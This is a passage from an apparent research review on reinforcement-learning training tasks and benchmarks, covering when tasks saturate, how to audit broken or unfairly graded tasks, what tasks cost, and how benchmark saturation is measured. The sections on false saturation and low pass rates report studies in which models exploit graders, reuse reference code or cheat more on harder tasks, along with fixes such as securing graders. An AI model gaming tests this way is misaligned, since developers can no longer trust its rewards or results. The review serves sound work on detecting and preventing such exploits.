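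Difficulty settings eventually run out. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, found that within months, frontier models went from barely beating this card game to winning more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, they win up to 20% of the time. That rate would be excellent for training, but once models master this setting, there is no harder one to move to.

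Even a contest with an open-ended score may need more content as contestants improve. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a web service run as fast as possible. Designers of earlier contests limited how much they put into the problem because they worried that teams wouldn't finish it. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026) explains that the designers included many more elements for 2026, with AI use unrestricted and coding agents now common. The service ran on five machines from the start, with delays between regions of the world.

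Mechanize's claim is more convincing for an environment than for a single task. A simulated company could provide years of work if designers kept adding objectives. But a static list of routing problems with open-ended scores could stay useful longer than an interactive environment with one bug to fix. The supply of new objectives and how far scores can still rise matter more to a task's useful life than interactivity does.

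That room for improvement is finite for most tasks. A delivery route has a shortest possible length, even if nobody can compute it, and a program can't run in fewer than zero cycles. Improvements also tend to shrink as scores approach the limit. Suppose the fastest possible date reader would score 1.20 and each stage of training halves the distance to that score. The policy's average score would go from 1.10 to 1.15, 1.175 and 1.1875, and only the first gain would be larger than the 0.03 of noise in a single timing.

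A score can also keep rising after the improvements stop being useful. Making the date library 10% faster could save real money for a company that processes billions of dates a day, but would make no noticeable difference to a program that reads twenty. The grader gives the speedup 1.10 in either case. A designer could base the reward on the processor time saved in actual use, and stop training on the task when another gain would be worth less than the cost of the rollouts needed to find it.

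## Checking that a hard task is solvable and fairly graded

A task that a model never solves may be very hard, or it may be broken. The instructions might leave out something the tests require, or the tests might reject correct answers. A few genuine successes prove that an easier task can be solved, but the developer has none for the hardest tasks.

As models improve, broken tasks also make up a growing share of the tasks they never solve. Suppose a pool contains 950 sound tasks and 50 broken ones that nobody can pass. A weak model never solves 450 of the sound tasks, so 10% of its unsolved tasks are broken. A stronger model never solves only 10 of the sound tasks, so 83% of its unsolved tasks are broken.

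### What a pass rate of zero means

Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable model. This rule is sensible for frontier models because they have already solved most of the sound tasks people give them.

Smaller models can show a similar pattern. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks made from real software issues. They had a model with 9 billion weights attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

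The mix can be very different elsewhere. Yue's *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* describes web tasks based on real users' requests. The team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the tasks that a weaker model never solved. In one batch, Opus completed about a third of these tasks and made substantial progress on about half.

Anthropic's rule is therefore better for choosing which tasks to inspect than which to delete. A model with a true pass rate of 0.1% on a task will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time. Such tasks may be the most worth keeping for the end of a long training run or for the next model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted some tasks at 0% for this reason. Another would avoid them unless a second person had solved the task without seeing the answer. Environment evolution deliberately pushes pass rates to zero, so deleting tasks by this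 rule would discard much of what it produces.

Zhang and colleagues also have evidence from training. Never-solved tasks that passed their audit earned an average reward of 7.6% during training, compared with 0.8% for the flawed ones. They then compared three training sets of 512 tasks each, using two outside tests:

| Training set | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 1.4 |
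| Original tasks, with the never-solved ones replaced | 0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 3.9 |

Replacing the never-solved tasks didn't help, but auditing did. Each figure is the average of only three runs, and one bad run lowers the middle figure, which would otherwise be 2.3. The experiment also used only one small model.

### Five checks on an ambiguous task

Suppose a designer writes a new task for the date library: "Write a script that finds every invalid date in the archive." The tests run `tools/check_dates.py`, but the prompt doesn't mention the script's name or folder. Anthropic describes the same flaw in Terminal-Bench, where tests assumed a file path that the instructions didn't give.

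Suppose the model writes a correct script 80% of the time but picks the expected name and folder only 5% of the time. Its pass rate is 4%, so the task looks hard but learnable. About 28% of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures, and GRPO would strongly reinforce each lucky choice of path. The pass rate could eventually climb to 80% without the model getting any better at finding invalid dates.

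| Check | Result for this task |
|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | It passes, because the designer knew the path |
| Run an empty solution | It fails, as it should |
| Have a second expert solve the task blind | The script works but probably fails the tests |
| Compare the instructions with the tests | The path appears only in the tests |
| Read the transcripts | Correct scripts got no reward because they were in other places |

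**The reference solution** proves that at least one answer can pass, but not that someone could find that answer from the prompt. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) recommends that the reference solution investigate the problem as an agent would. If the solution goes straight to the answer, the designer may have relied on knowledge the agent doesn't have.

**The empty solution** catches a grader that passes everything. SWE-Gym accepted its tasks after checking only that the reference fix passed and the original code failed, but Zhang and colleagues found that 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. The true number may be lower, because two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect test conditions themselves and both confirmed only 33.

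**A blind solve** is much stronger evidence. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used blind solves to repair a set of 731 coding tasks. Whenever an engineer corrected a task's instructions during the main review, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, had to solve the task from the corrected instructions. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours on the review, or about two hours for each of the 200 suspect tasks.

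Blind solves take longer as tasks get harder, since a task that takes one expert two weeks takes a second expert another two weeks to check. A failed blind solve is also weak evidence that the task is flawed, because the second expert may have found it too difficult.

**Comparing instructions with tests** can reveal unfair grading without anyone having to solve the whole task unaided. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models examine each condition in the tests. When either model suspected that a condition was unfair, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the instructions but differed from the reference solution on the detail being tested. If the tests rejected a reasonable alternative, the task needed repair or removal.

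The usual repair is to add the missing requirement to the instructions. One added sentence raised the model's successes on one task from zero to seven out of eight. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions for 18 tasks that every system they tested had failed, and every frontier system then solved 15 of them. Some tasks can't be repaired this way because stating the requirement would give away the solution.

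**Reading transcripts** catches problems that are hard to spot from the task files alone. Dan and colleagues used one AI audit to compare task files and another to review failed attempts. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a similar check for training tasks, in which an auditing agent reads four attempts along with the tests and the reference solution.

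An AI reviewer may not be able to solve the task either, but Yue argues that it doesn't need to, because it can learn from comparing many attempts. When Yue's team had a reviewer read one attempt at a time, it sometimes recorded an agent's false claim as a fact and then marked later correct answers wrong. The team switched to a reviewer that reads 18 attempts by nine models and checks the facts on the live web. Comparing attempts also shows when agents interpreted a request differently, which means the task's wording is at fault.

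These checks matter most for tasks that the model sometimes solves. In Zhang and colleagues' original training set, flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups, compared with 0.9% for flawed tasks that it never solved. In one flawed task that it sometimes solved, the model had to add a warning to a program, and the tests required the exact wording of the original developers' warning. All eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that wording passed, so a filter based on pass rates would keep the task.

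### Kinds of difficulty

A task can pass all five checks and still be hard for an uninteresting reason. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, argues that difficulty should come from working out how to solve the problem. The table applies the guide's distinctions to the leap-day task.

| Source of difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem itself | The crash happens only when a leap day coincides with a clock change |
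| Vague wording | The prompt says "make the dates work properly" |
| Tedium | The same simple bug appears in 300 files |
| Arbitrary format | The agent has to report the fix in a complicated data structure |
| Scarce resources | The machine has very little memory, and the prompt doesn't say so |

If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number, the task has measured attention to formatting. Bercovich prefers a short prompt that states the goal clearly and leaves the method to the agent. Each extra detail in the prompt could conflict with the tests.

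These are one reviewer's opinions, and the right kind of difficulty depends on the skill the designer wants to teach. Someone training a bookkeeping agent may want it to process 300 invoices without a mistake. Vague wording is harder to justify, unless the agent can ask what the user meant, as in Hugging Face's shopping environments.

Designers also can't rely on their own sense of what is hard. Bercovich points out that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds but get stuck in an interactive program that people find easy. GPT-5 failed one task because it opened a text editor that it couldn't operate. This was clear from the transcript but wouldn't have been from the pass rate.

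### How few public environments survive

Fan and colleagues collected 47,678 public terminal environments for their work on environment evolution and kept 127. To be kept, an environment had to meet written quality criteria and have a reference solution that passed the tests. It also had to be hard enough that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at most four of eight attempts.

This figure isn't the share of public environments that work, because a sound environment would fail the filter if Opus 5 solved it five times out of eight. Fan and colleagues don't report how many environments each filter removed, so the share of difficult environments that passed the quality checks is unknown. It would be about 27% if 1% of the collection was difficult enough, and under 3% if 10% was.

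A difficulty filter used alone would also favour broken tasks, because a task that nobody can pass always meets a limit of at most four successes in eight attempts. A developer who selects for difficulty therefore needs stricter quality checks than one who takes tasks at random.

### False saturation

Tests can also accept wrong answers, so a model may appear to have mastered a task when it has only learned to satisfy the grader. This is called *false saturation*. The model may be exploiting the grader, or it may simply have made a mistake that the tests don't catch.

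Wrong answers that pass are common, though estimates vary with the definition of "wrong". Zhang and colleagues found that 26% of the 1,854 different passing patches (sets of code changes) they examined on their audited tasks broke something that had worked before. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that about 19% of 873 successful attempts from a public training set behaved differently from the reference fix in a case that the task described. AI reviewers judged most of these differences harmless or unclear, and classed 6.9% of all 873 attempts as wrong fixes.

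If a policy passes a task's tests 95% of the time but a quarter of its passing answers are wrong, it solves the task only about 71% of the time. About two-thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain only passes, and in the other groups, right and wrong answers that pass get the same reward. A scheduler would probably retire the task as mastered while the policy still had plenty to learn from it.

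A developer can look for false saturation by grading old answers with tests that weren't used in training. Zhang and colleagues wrote extra tests for 143 tasks, which caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. Training with these tests lowered the reward on those tasks by about 13 points. But after a short training run, the new policy passed the extra tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the old one in the team's two comparisons.

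Stricter tests can also make a task impossible. Rajan found that 62% of the repair tests written by an AI model failed on the reference fix, so each new test has to go through the same checks as the original ones.

### Do very low pass rates encourage reward hacking?

When a model almost never solves a task honestly, an exploit may be its most likely way to get any reward. This suggests the conjecture that training on tasks with very low pass rates encourages reward hacking more than training on easier ones.

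Exploits, like lucky guesses, make up a larger share of successes when honest solutions are rare. If a policy uses an exploit in 1% of its rollouts and solves the task honestly in only 0.1%, about 91% of its rewarded rollouts use the exploit. GRPO would then mostly reinforce the exploit, making it more common in later groups.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors, reports that smaller models often reused the reference code instead of writing their own. It attributes this to a lack of rewards for honest solutions. The developers switched to a stronger model so that honest solutions would earn rewards too. The stronger model still found some exploits, and the developers didn't run a controlled comparison.

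Tests of finished models also support part of the conjecture. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models standard and harder versions of the same tasks, with the same exploits available. Every model used exploits more often on the harder versions, with the rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in three puzzles and found that most models used them more as the puzzles got harder. These studies measured how often models used exploits, not what RL would teach them.

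In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models began to cheat during training when their rate of honest success levelled off or fell. This timing also suggests that failing to improve honestly may lead models to cheat, though a fall in honest success could instead be a result of the cheating.

Other results go against the conjecture. The same models cheated less on difficult programming problems than on easier ones, possibly because the exploit was also harder to carry out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports signs of reward hacking in 57% of judgments overall, but only 16% for a classification task with no real pattern to find. The tasks contained different shortcuts, so this comparison doesn't isolate difficulty. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, so some apparent effects of difficulty may be due to poor wording.

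Zhang and colleagues' training runs are the most direct counterevidence. Their policy earned almost no reward on the flawed tasks it had never solved, so it evidently didn't learn to exploit them. But it attempted each task only about 20 times per run and couldn't see the tests. Also, 19% to 36% of passing patches were wrong at every level of difficulty. That share should have varied much more if exploits behaved as in the arithmetic above, although many of these patches were probably mistakes rather than exploits.

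The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that models turn to exploits more often when honest work gets harder and an exploit stays easy. To test the full conjecture, someone could train one copy of a model on tasks with a 30% pass rate and another copy on tasks with a 1% pass rate, with the same exploit available in both sets.

Developers can close off exploits without waiting for that experiment. Thaman made the environments more secure, partly by restricting access to files and protecting the grading process. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. Dan and colleagues block internet access and grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so tampering elsewhere on the agent's machine can't affect the score. Bercovich suggests asking a model to cheat on a task before the task is released, and reports that an audit of five public collections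 found exploits in more than 15% of tasks.

A secure grader may not stay secure as models improve. Rajan asked two Claude models to find patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks without matching the reference fix's behaviour. The older model succeeded on 22% of the tasks and the newer one on 58%. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves. Developers who reuse old tasks to train a stronger model should therefore retest the graders with a model at least as strong.

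## What a training task costs and how long it lasts

A hard task takes skilled people a long time to write and check, and it is useful only while the policy can still learn from it. Two tasks with the same price can therefore differ greatly in cost per useful training run.

### Prices in early 2026

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder of an environment company said $20,000 was rare but possible, and that figure came up mainly for very complex software tasks.

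The environment can cost extra. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack. If 200 tasks share each replica, the website replica adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack replica adds $1,500.

Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights to a task. Exclusivity probably doesn't make the task last longer, because the buyer's own training saturates it. The buyer is paying to keep the task away from competitors.

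These figures come from a small group that includes many sellers, who benefit if buyers expect high prices. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs confirmed the range for tasks, which makes it more credible.

### The compute spent on each task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that labs would soon pay much more per task because the compute spent on each one was rising so fast. They estimated that cost in August 2025 for a year ahead:

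1. A rollout of a frontier task used about 100,000 tokens, and transcripts were growing fivefold a year, so it would soon use 500,000.
2. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's model Grok 4, one rollout would cost $7.50.
3. A group of 64 rollouts would cost $480.
4. If a lab used the task in five runs, the total would be $2,400.

At 100,000 tokens per rollout, the same calculation gives $480 over five runs, which is why they thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than about $500 for a task.

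The $15 price is the most doubtful input because it is what customers pay, which reflects the lab's cost only if the lab could otherwise have sold that compute. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* summarizes a July 2026 podcast in which the research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's profit margin on such sales at 85% or more. At that margin, $2,400 of tokens would cost the lab at most $360 to produce.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the inference cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. That would cancel out the growth in transcript length if the model's ability stayed fixed, but labs train stronger models each year, so they don't get the full saving.

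Erdil and his co-authors also have a financial interest in the answer, because their company, Mechanize, sells environments, and a high compute bill makes an expensive task look like a sensible purchase. Still, they state their inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation with different ones.

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a much lower estimate for hard coding tasks. It puts a long rollout at $0.10 to $1 and guesses that a lab might run 100 to 1,000 of them, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's 320 rollouts fall within that range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost of a rollout. At Redwood's prices, 320 rollouts would cost $32 to $320.

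A commenter on the Redwood Research post thought its total was 10 to 100 times too low. Mechanize's figure is probably closer for the longest coding tasks at customer prices. The lower figure seems more realistic for a large training mix, where many tasks need far fewer than 500,000 tokens.

### When to start and stop using a task

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, with the 0% tasks becoming learnable later. The same interviewee said a developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

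These thresholds can be checked with the formula for mixed groups. The table uses groups of eight and Mechanize's figure of $7.50 per rollout. A cheaper rollout would lower every amount in the last column by the same proportion.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups | Compute per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (1 in 128) | 6% | $990 |
| 2% | 15% | $400 |
| 30% | 94% | $64 |
| 50% | 99% | $60 |
| 70% | 94% | $64 |
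| 90% | 57% | $105 |
| 99% | 8% | $780 |

The minimum of 2% to 3% makes sense, because below it each mixed group gets very expensive.

One success in 128 rollouts is a looser requirement, and a task with a true pass rate of only 0.5% would meet it almost half the time. It is more useful as evidence that the task can be solved at all. At $7.50 per rollout, the check costs $960, about as much as a typical task.

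The 70% rule is harder to justify. At that pass rate, 94% of groups are still mixed, and replacing the task with one at 50% saves only about $3 of compute per mixed group. A new $1,000 task would have to produce more than 300 mixed groups to pay for itself through compute savings. At a 90% pass rate, the saving is $45 per mixed group, so about 22 mixed groups would be enough.

The rule must therefore depend on the developer having a better use for the compute. A developer who owns harder tasks can switch to them without buying anything, and training on them may improve the model more. Suppose training raises the log-odds of success by 3 on two tasks. The success rate would rise from 70% to 98% on the easier task, a gain of 28 percentage points, and from 30% to 90% on the harder one, a gain of 60. Models often improve more slowly on harder tasks, which would narrow the difference.

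A developer with few spare tasks should probably keep using each task well past 70%, while a developer with many untouched tasks can move on sooner.

### Cost per informative run

A training run is informative for a task if the task still produces mixed groups during the run. The table shows the cost per informative run of a $1,000 task, and the last column adds Mechanize's $480 for compute.

| Informative runs | Task cost per run | With compute |
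|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,480 |
| 2 | $500 | $980 |
| 5 | $200 | $680 |

A more expensive task can be the better buy if it lasts longer. A $2,000 task that lasts five runs costs $400 per run, less than a $500 task that lasts only one.

A task can saturate in one run and still be useful in the next, because each run changes only its own copy of the model. If a developer tries five training methods on the same starting model, the leap-day task has the same pass rate at the start of all five runs. The task stops being useful when the developer moves to a starting model that already solves it, so the number of informative runs depends on how many experiments the developer runs before then.

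A training task can stop being useful quickly. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* (Niederman, Yang and Erdil, 2026) discusses how Mechanize builds tasks. In it, Erdil says that about a year earlier, most coding environments gave the model a list of specific requirements and graded it on whether it met them. Developers could often take both the task and the tests from a public repository. Newer models follow such instructions too well for these tasks to work.

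Tasks with many rare complications should stay useful longer. In one Mechanize test, a model has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that imitates the games console. The grader can compare the emulator's output with that of a perfect reference emulator. At the time of the discussion, the models' emulators usually started games correctly but failed once play began, because the models rarely tested them by playing. Once a model fixes the obvious bugs, others remain that may appear only once in a million frames, so it could keep improving for a long time.

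Environments can also outlast their tasks. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes combining a Slack replica with a browser and a code editor, so that someone can message the model halfway through a job to ask for a change. A developer who owns the replicas can write harder tasks without paying for the software again.

### A few expensive tasks or many cheap ones

Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. According to a news report that Barber and Denain cite, Anthropic discussed spending more than that in the year from September 2025, so a large lab does face a choice between more environments and more expensive ones.

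Erdil and colleagues favour fewer, better tasks. They expect cheap generated tasks to be less varied and to give a weaker signal, which wastes the compute spent on them. They argue that if a lab spends $2,400 on compute for a task, it makes little sense to spend only $100 on the task itself.

The compute cost alone doesn't justify buying expensive tasks. With $2,400 of compute, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so the cheap task is better value if it teaches the model more than 57% as much as the expensive one. At Redwood's prices, with compute at only $320, that threshold falls to 18%, which makes the argument for expensive tasks much weaker. A lab that can't get more compute at any price would still want the tasks that teach the most per rollout.

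Mathematics problems can be cheap to produce in large numbers. Building DeepMath-103K took $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours, or about $1.34 and 1.2 GPU hours for each of its 103,000 problems. At $2 per GPU hour, the total would be about $390,000, enough to buy 390 software tasks at $1,000 each.

But a model trained on Zeng and colleagues' 400 procedural environments did better than one trained on DeepMath-103K. This counts against Mechanize's low opinion of generated tasks, at least for small models and reasoning puzzles. It also suggests a compromise in which people carefully build generators that then produce tasks almost for free. If an engineer spent $8,000 worth of time on a generator that produced 1,000 useful tasks, the cost would fall to $8 per task. Redwood Research similarly expects developers to make environments in batches.

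For software tasks that nobody can generate this way, checking quality seems worth the money. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on audited tasks gained more than twice as much as one trained on as many unaudited tasks. Erdil argues that bad tasks can also teach bad habits. When tests depend on a detail missing from the instructions, he says, a model learns to guess what the tests contain and neglect everything else. He has often seen models write a pop-up form that closes and loses the user's text if the user releases the mouse outside the box while selecting text, a bug that a simple test wouldn't catch. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't support it with a controlled experiment.

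A high price doesn't guarantee a good task either. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts now spend most of their time making tasks hard enough for frontier models, and that the results are often contrived. One example is a request for a travel itinerary with a prompt of more than 1,000 words, which a real user would find harder to write than the itinerary itself. The paper recommends basing tasks on recordings of people at work.

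Niederman and colleagues partly contradict Mechanize's earlier argument. Yang says labs want cheaper RL environments in very large quantities but will pay more per task for evaluations, which researchers use to compare versions of a model. Erdil adds that a training run typically uses a task only a couple of times, because too much repetition hurts generalization. A lab may run an evaluation on hundreds of versions, with dozens of attempts per task. At 24 attempts on each of 200 versions, for example, a task would be used for 4,800 rollouts, 15 times as many as in Mechanize's training estimate. The argument that expensive compute justifies an expensive task is therefore stronger for evaluations than for training.

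### Did the price forecast come true?

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year labs would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. In early 2026, Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000 per task was still mostly below the predicted price.

By July, prices for good coding tasks had reached the predicted level. Kan and colleagues reported that frontier labs would pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task. They also reported that Mechanize pays engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, or about $8,000 in salary per task. In the podcast that 许 summarizes, SemiAnalysis put the best coding tasks above $10,000.

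These figures support the forecast for good coding tasks, but not for the average task. Kan and colleagues also work for SemiAnalysis, so the two reported prices aren't independent. Neither price is an average across all the tasks a lab buys, and Yang's description of bulk purchases suggests the average is much lower.

Erdil and colleagues were partly right to predict that full-time specialists would replace large numbers of low-paid contractors. Meta has assigned about 3,000 engineers to making tasks and environments full-time. But contractors are still common. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI labs, logged about 2.5 million hours of work in the second quarter of 2026. Contractors now cost more than $100 an hour on average, so $5,000 would pay for at most 50 hours of work.

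Labs are buying quantity as well as quality. SemiAnalysis expects frontier labs to spend well over $10 billion in total on RL data in 2026. That is small compared with computing costs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, though that includes more than RL training.

Prices in China seem lower, but they are for records that a developer still has to turn into tasks with graders. In November, 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reported 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430) for a record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. Buyers now compare training results with and without a supplier's data, and they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess.

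## How benchmark saturation is measured and what predicts it

An evaluation task is useful only while it helps researchers tell models apart, which requires the models to differ in their chance of solving it. If one model solves a task 80% of the time and another 60%, the first scores an average of 0.2 points more per attempt. If both always solve it, or both never do, running it more times won't distinguish them.

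### The information in a test item

Test designers call each question or task an *item*, and they have a formula for how much an item reveals. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a version in which each model has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The chance of a correct answer is

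p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply it rises with ability. The information that one answer gives about θ is the squared slope of this curve divided by the variance of a pass/fail result. The slope is a·p(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p), so

information = a² p(1 − p)

This contains the same p(1 − p) factor as the argument for training on tasks with a 50% pass rate. It peaks at a²/4 when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

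| Chance of success | Information (a = 1) | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

Raising ability by one unit takes an item from 50% to 73%, which is easy to notice, but from 99% only to 99.6%.

An item's discrimination, or how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, also matters. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as correct. This makes sense because stronger models are no more likely than weaker ones to give the wrong answer in the key.

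The formula describes how well an item separates a model from others of nearly the same ability. If one model always solves an item and another never does, the item separates those two perfectly, even though p(1 − p) is zero for both. In the theory, such an item has very high discrimination and a difficulty between the two models' abilities.

The most informative items change as a model improves. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, the most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. They therefore built a test that repeatedly estimates the model's ability and chooses the most informative item for that level. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, this test used a fiftieth as many items as random selection and gave more valid, less noisy results. However, choosing items this way can't make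 a benchmark useful again once it has run out of hard items.

It can also be hard to tell which items no longer provide information about the models being tested. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the estimated information falls to nearly zero for a large share of items, especially for the weakest and strongest models. This happens partly because the calculation treats each item's estimated difficulty as exact. Averaging over a range of plausible difficulties largely avoids the problem, so some items that look useless may just have a badly estimated difficulty.

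### The saturation index

Leaderboards often publish only total scores, which aren't enough to calculate the information in each item. Akhtar and colleagues therefore built a saturation index from the scores of the top five models, s₁ to s₅:

1. Subtract the fifth score from the first.
2. Estimate the standard error of that gap, √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m], where *m* is the effective number of items.
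3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get *R*.
4. Calculate the index, exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "high" from 0.7, and "very high" from 0.9.

By default, *m* is the square root of the number of items. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 90%, and the fifth-best scores 86%.

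| | Default (m = 22.4) | All items counted (m = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 9.7 points | 2.1 points |
| *R* | 0.41 | 1.95 |
| Saturation index | 0.84 (high) | 0.02 (low) |

The same scores can lead to opposite conclusions about saturation, depending on whether the index uses the number of test items or its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep test size from affecting the index too strongly, but it treats 500 items as only as much evidence as 22. All five real benchmarks in the study's worked examples change category when every item counts.

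The labels can still mislead when every item is counted. Researchers usually require a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors to call a difference significant, and the gap in the example is just under that, yet it earns a "low" rating. The scores of five equally good models would typically spread over about 1.6 standard errors by chance alone. With all items counted, that spread gives an index of about 0.07, so the formula would report low saturation even though the models are equally good. The index is more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether particular models differ.

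The formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate exams, one of which might have been easier. But the models answer the same items, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) did this for pairs of models on many benchmarks. The standard error of the difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's score, or roughly 30% less than the formula gives. The 4-point gap in the example would then be 2.6 to 3 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

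Averaging over repeated attempts at each item lets researchers detect even smaller differences between models. In Wang's example, models solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. If researchers compare the models' overall scores as if they came from separate exams, the smallest difference they can detect is about 11 percentage points. Comparing results item by item lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Leading models that seem tied after one attempt per item may therefore not be tied.

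### Leaders can tie far below the ceiling

The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models are tied but not near the ceiling. It has no separate estimate of the ceiling. The study uses the best score so far instead, so the top model on every benchmark is at the ceiling by definition.

The table shows five of the study's examples, with the index recalculated to count every item in the last column.

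| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Index | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

LiveBench gets the highest index, although its best model scored only about 79%, compared with 99.2% on MATH-500. Scores near the middle of the range have larger standard errors, so a one-point gap counts for less there and the formula, if anything, gives a higher index to a benchmark far from its ceiling. A new kind of model may end the stagnation on such a benchmark by pulling ahead. Akhtar and colleagues say this happened on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

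Scores can also level off below 100% because no model could do better. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that some tasks depend on information missing from the prompt. If the "right" ending to a story depends on a reader's taste, even a perfect model will sometimes miss it. Majumdar applied the saturation index to four kinds of benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, even though most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum.

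That pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Current models might share a weakness in writing that later models will overcome, or the graders might be inconsistent. Errors in an answer key also lower the highest score an honest model can reach. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to read the items the top-scoring models fail.

Deveci and Ataman (2025) use a simple cutoff in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks they collected from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were saturated. But the rule would count LiveBench as unsaturated at 79%, even though the leading models were almost tied, and would count a benchmark as saturated even if the leading models scored 85% and 95%. Publishing the top score along with the gap between the leading models and the standard error of that gap would avoid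 both mistakes.

### What predicts saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-based benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each. Most of the benchmarks came from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and these had to appear in at least five of the reports. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60, including 14 where it was very high. These figures describe models from about a year ago, and some have probably changed since.

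They then tested which properties go with a higher index:

| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Age | Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated |
| Number of items | Larger benchmarks are less saturated |
| Private test items | No detected effect |
| Open-ended answers instead of multiple choice | No detected effect |
| Items built from templates | No detected effect |
| Several languages | Less saturated, but these benchmarks are also younger |
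| Written by experts | Possibly less saturated at the same age |

Age and size were the steadiest predictors in a regression that considered the properties together, but neither result is as strong as that suggests.

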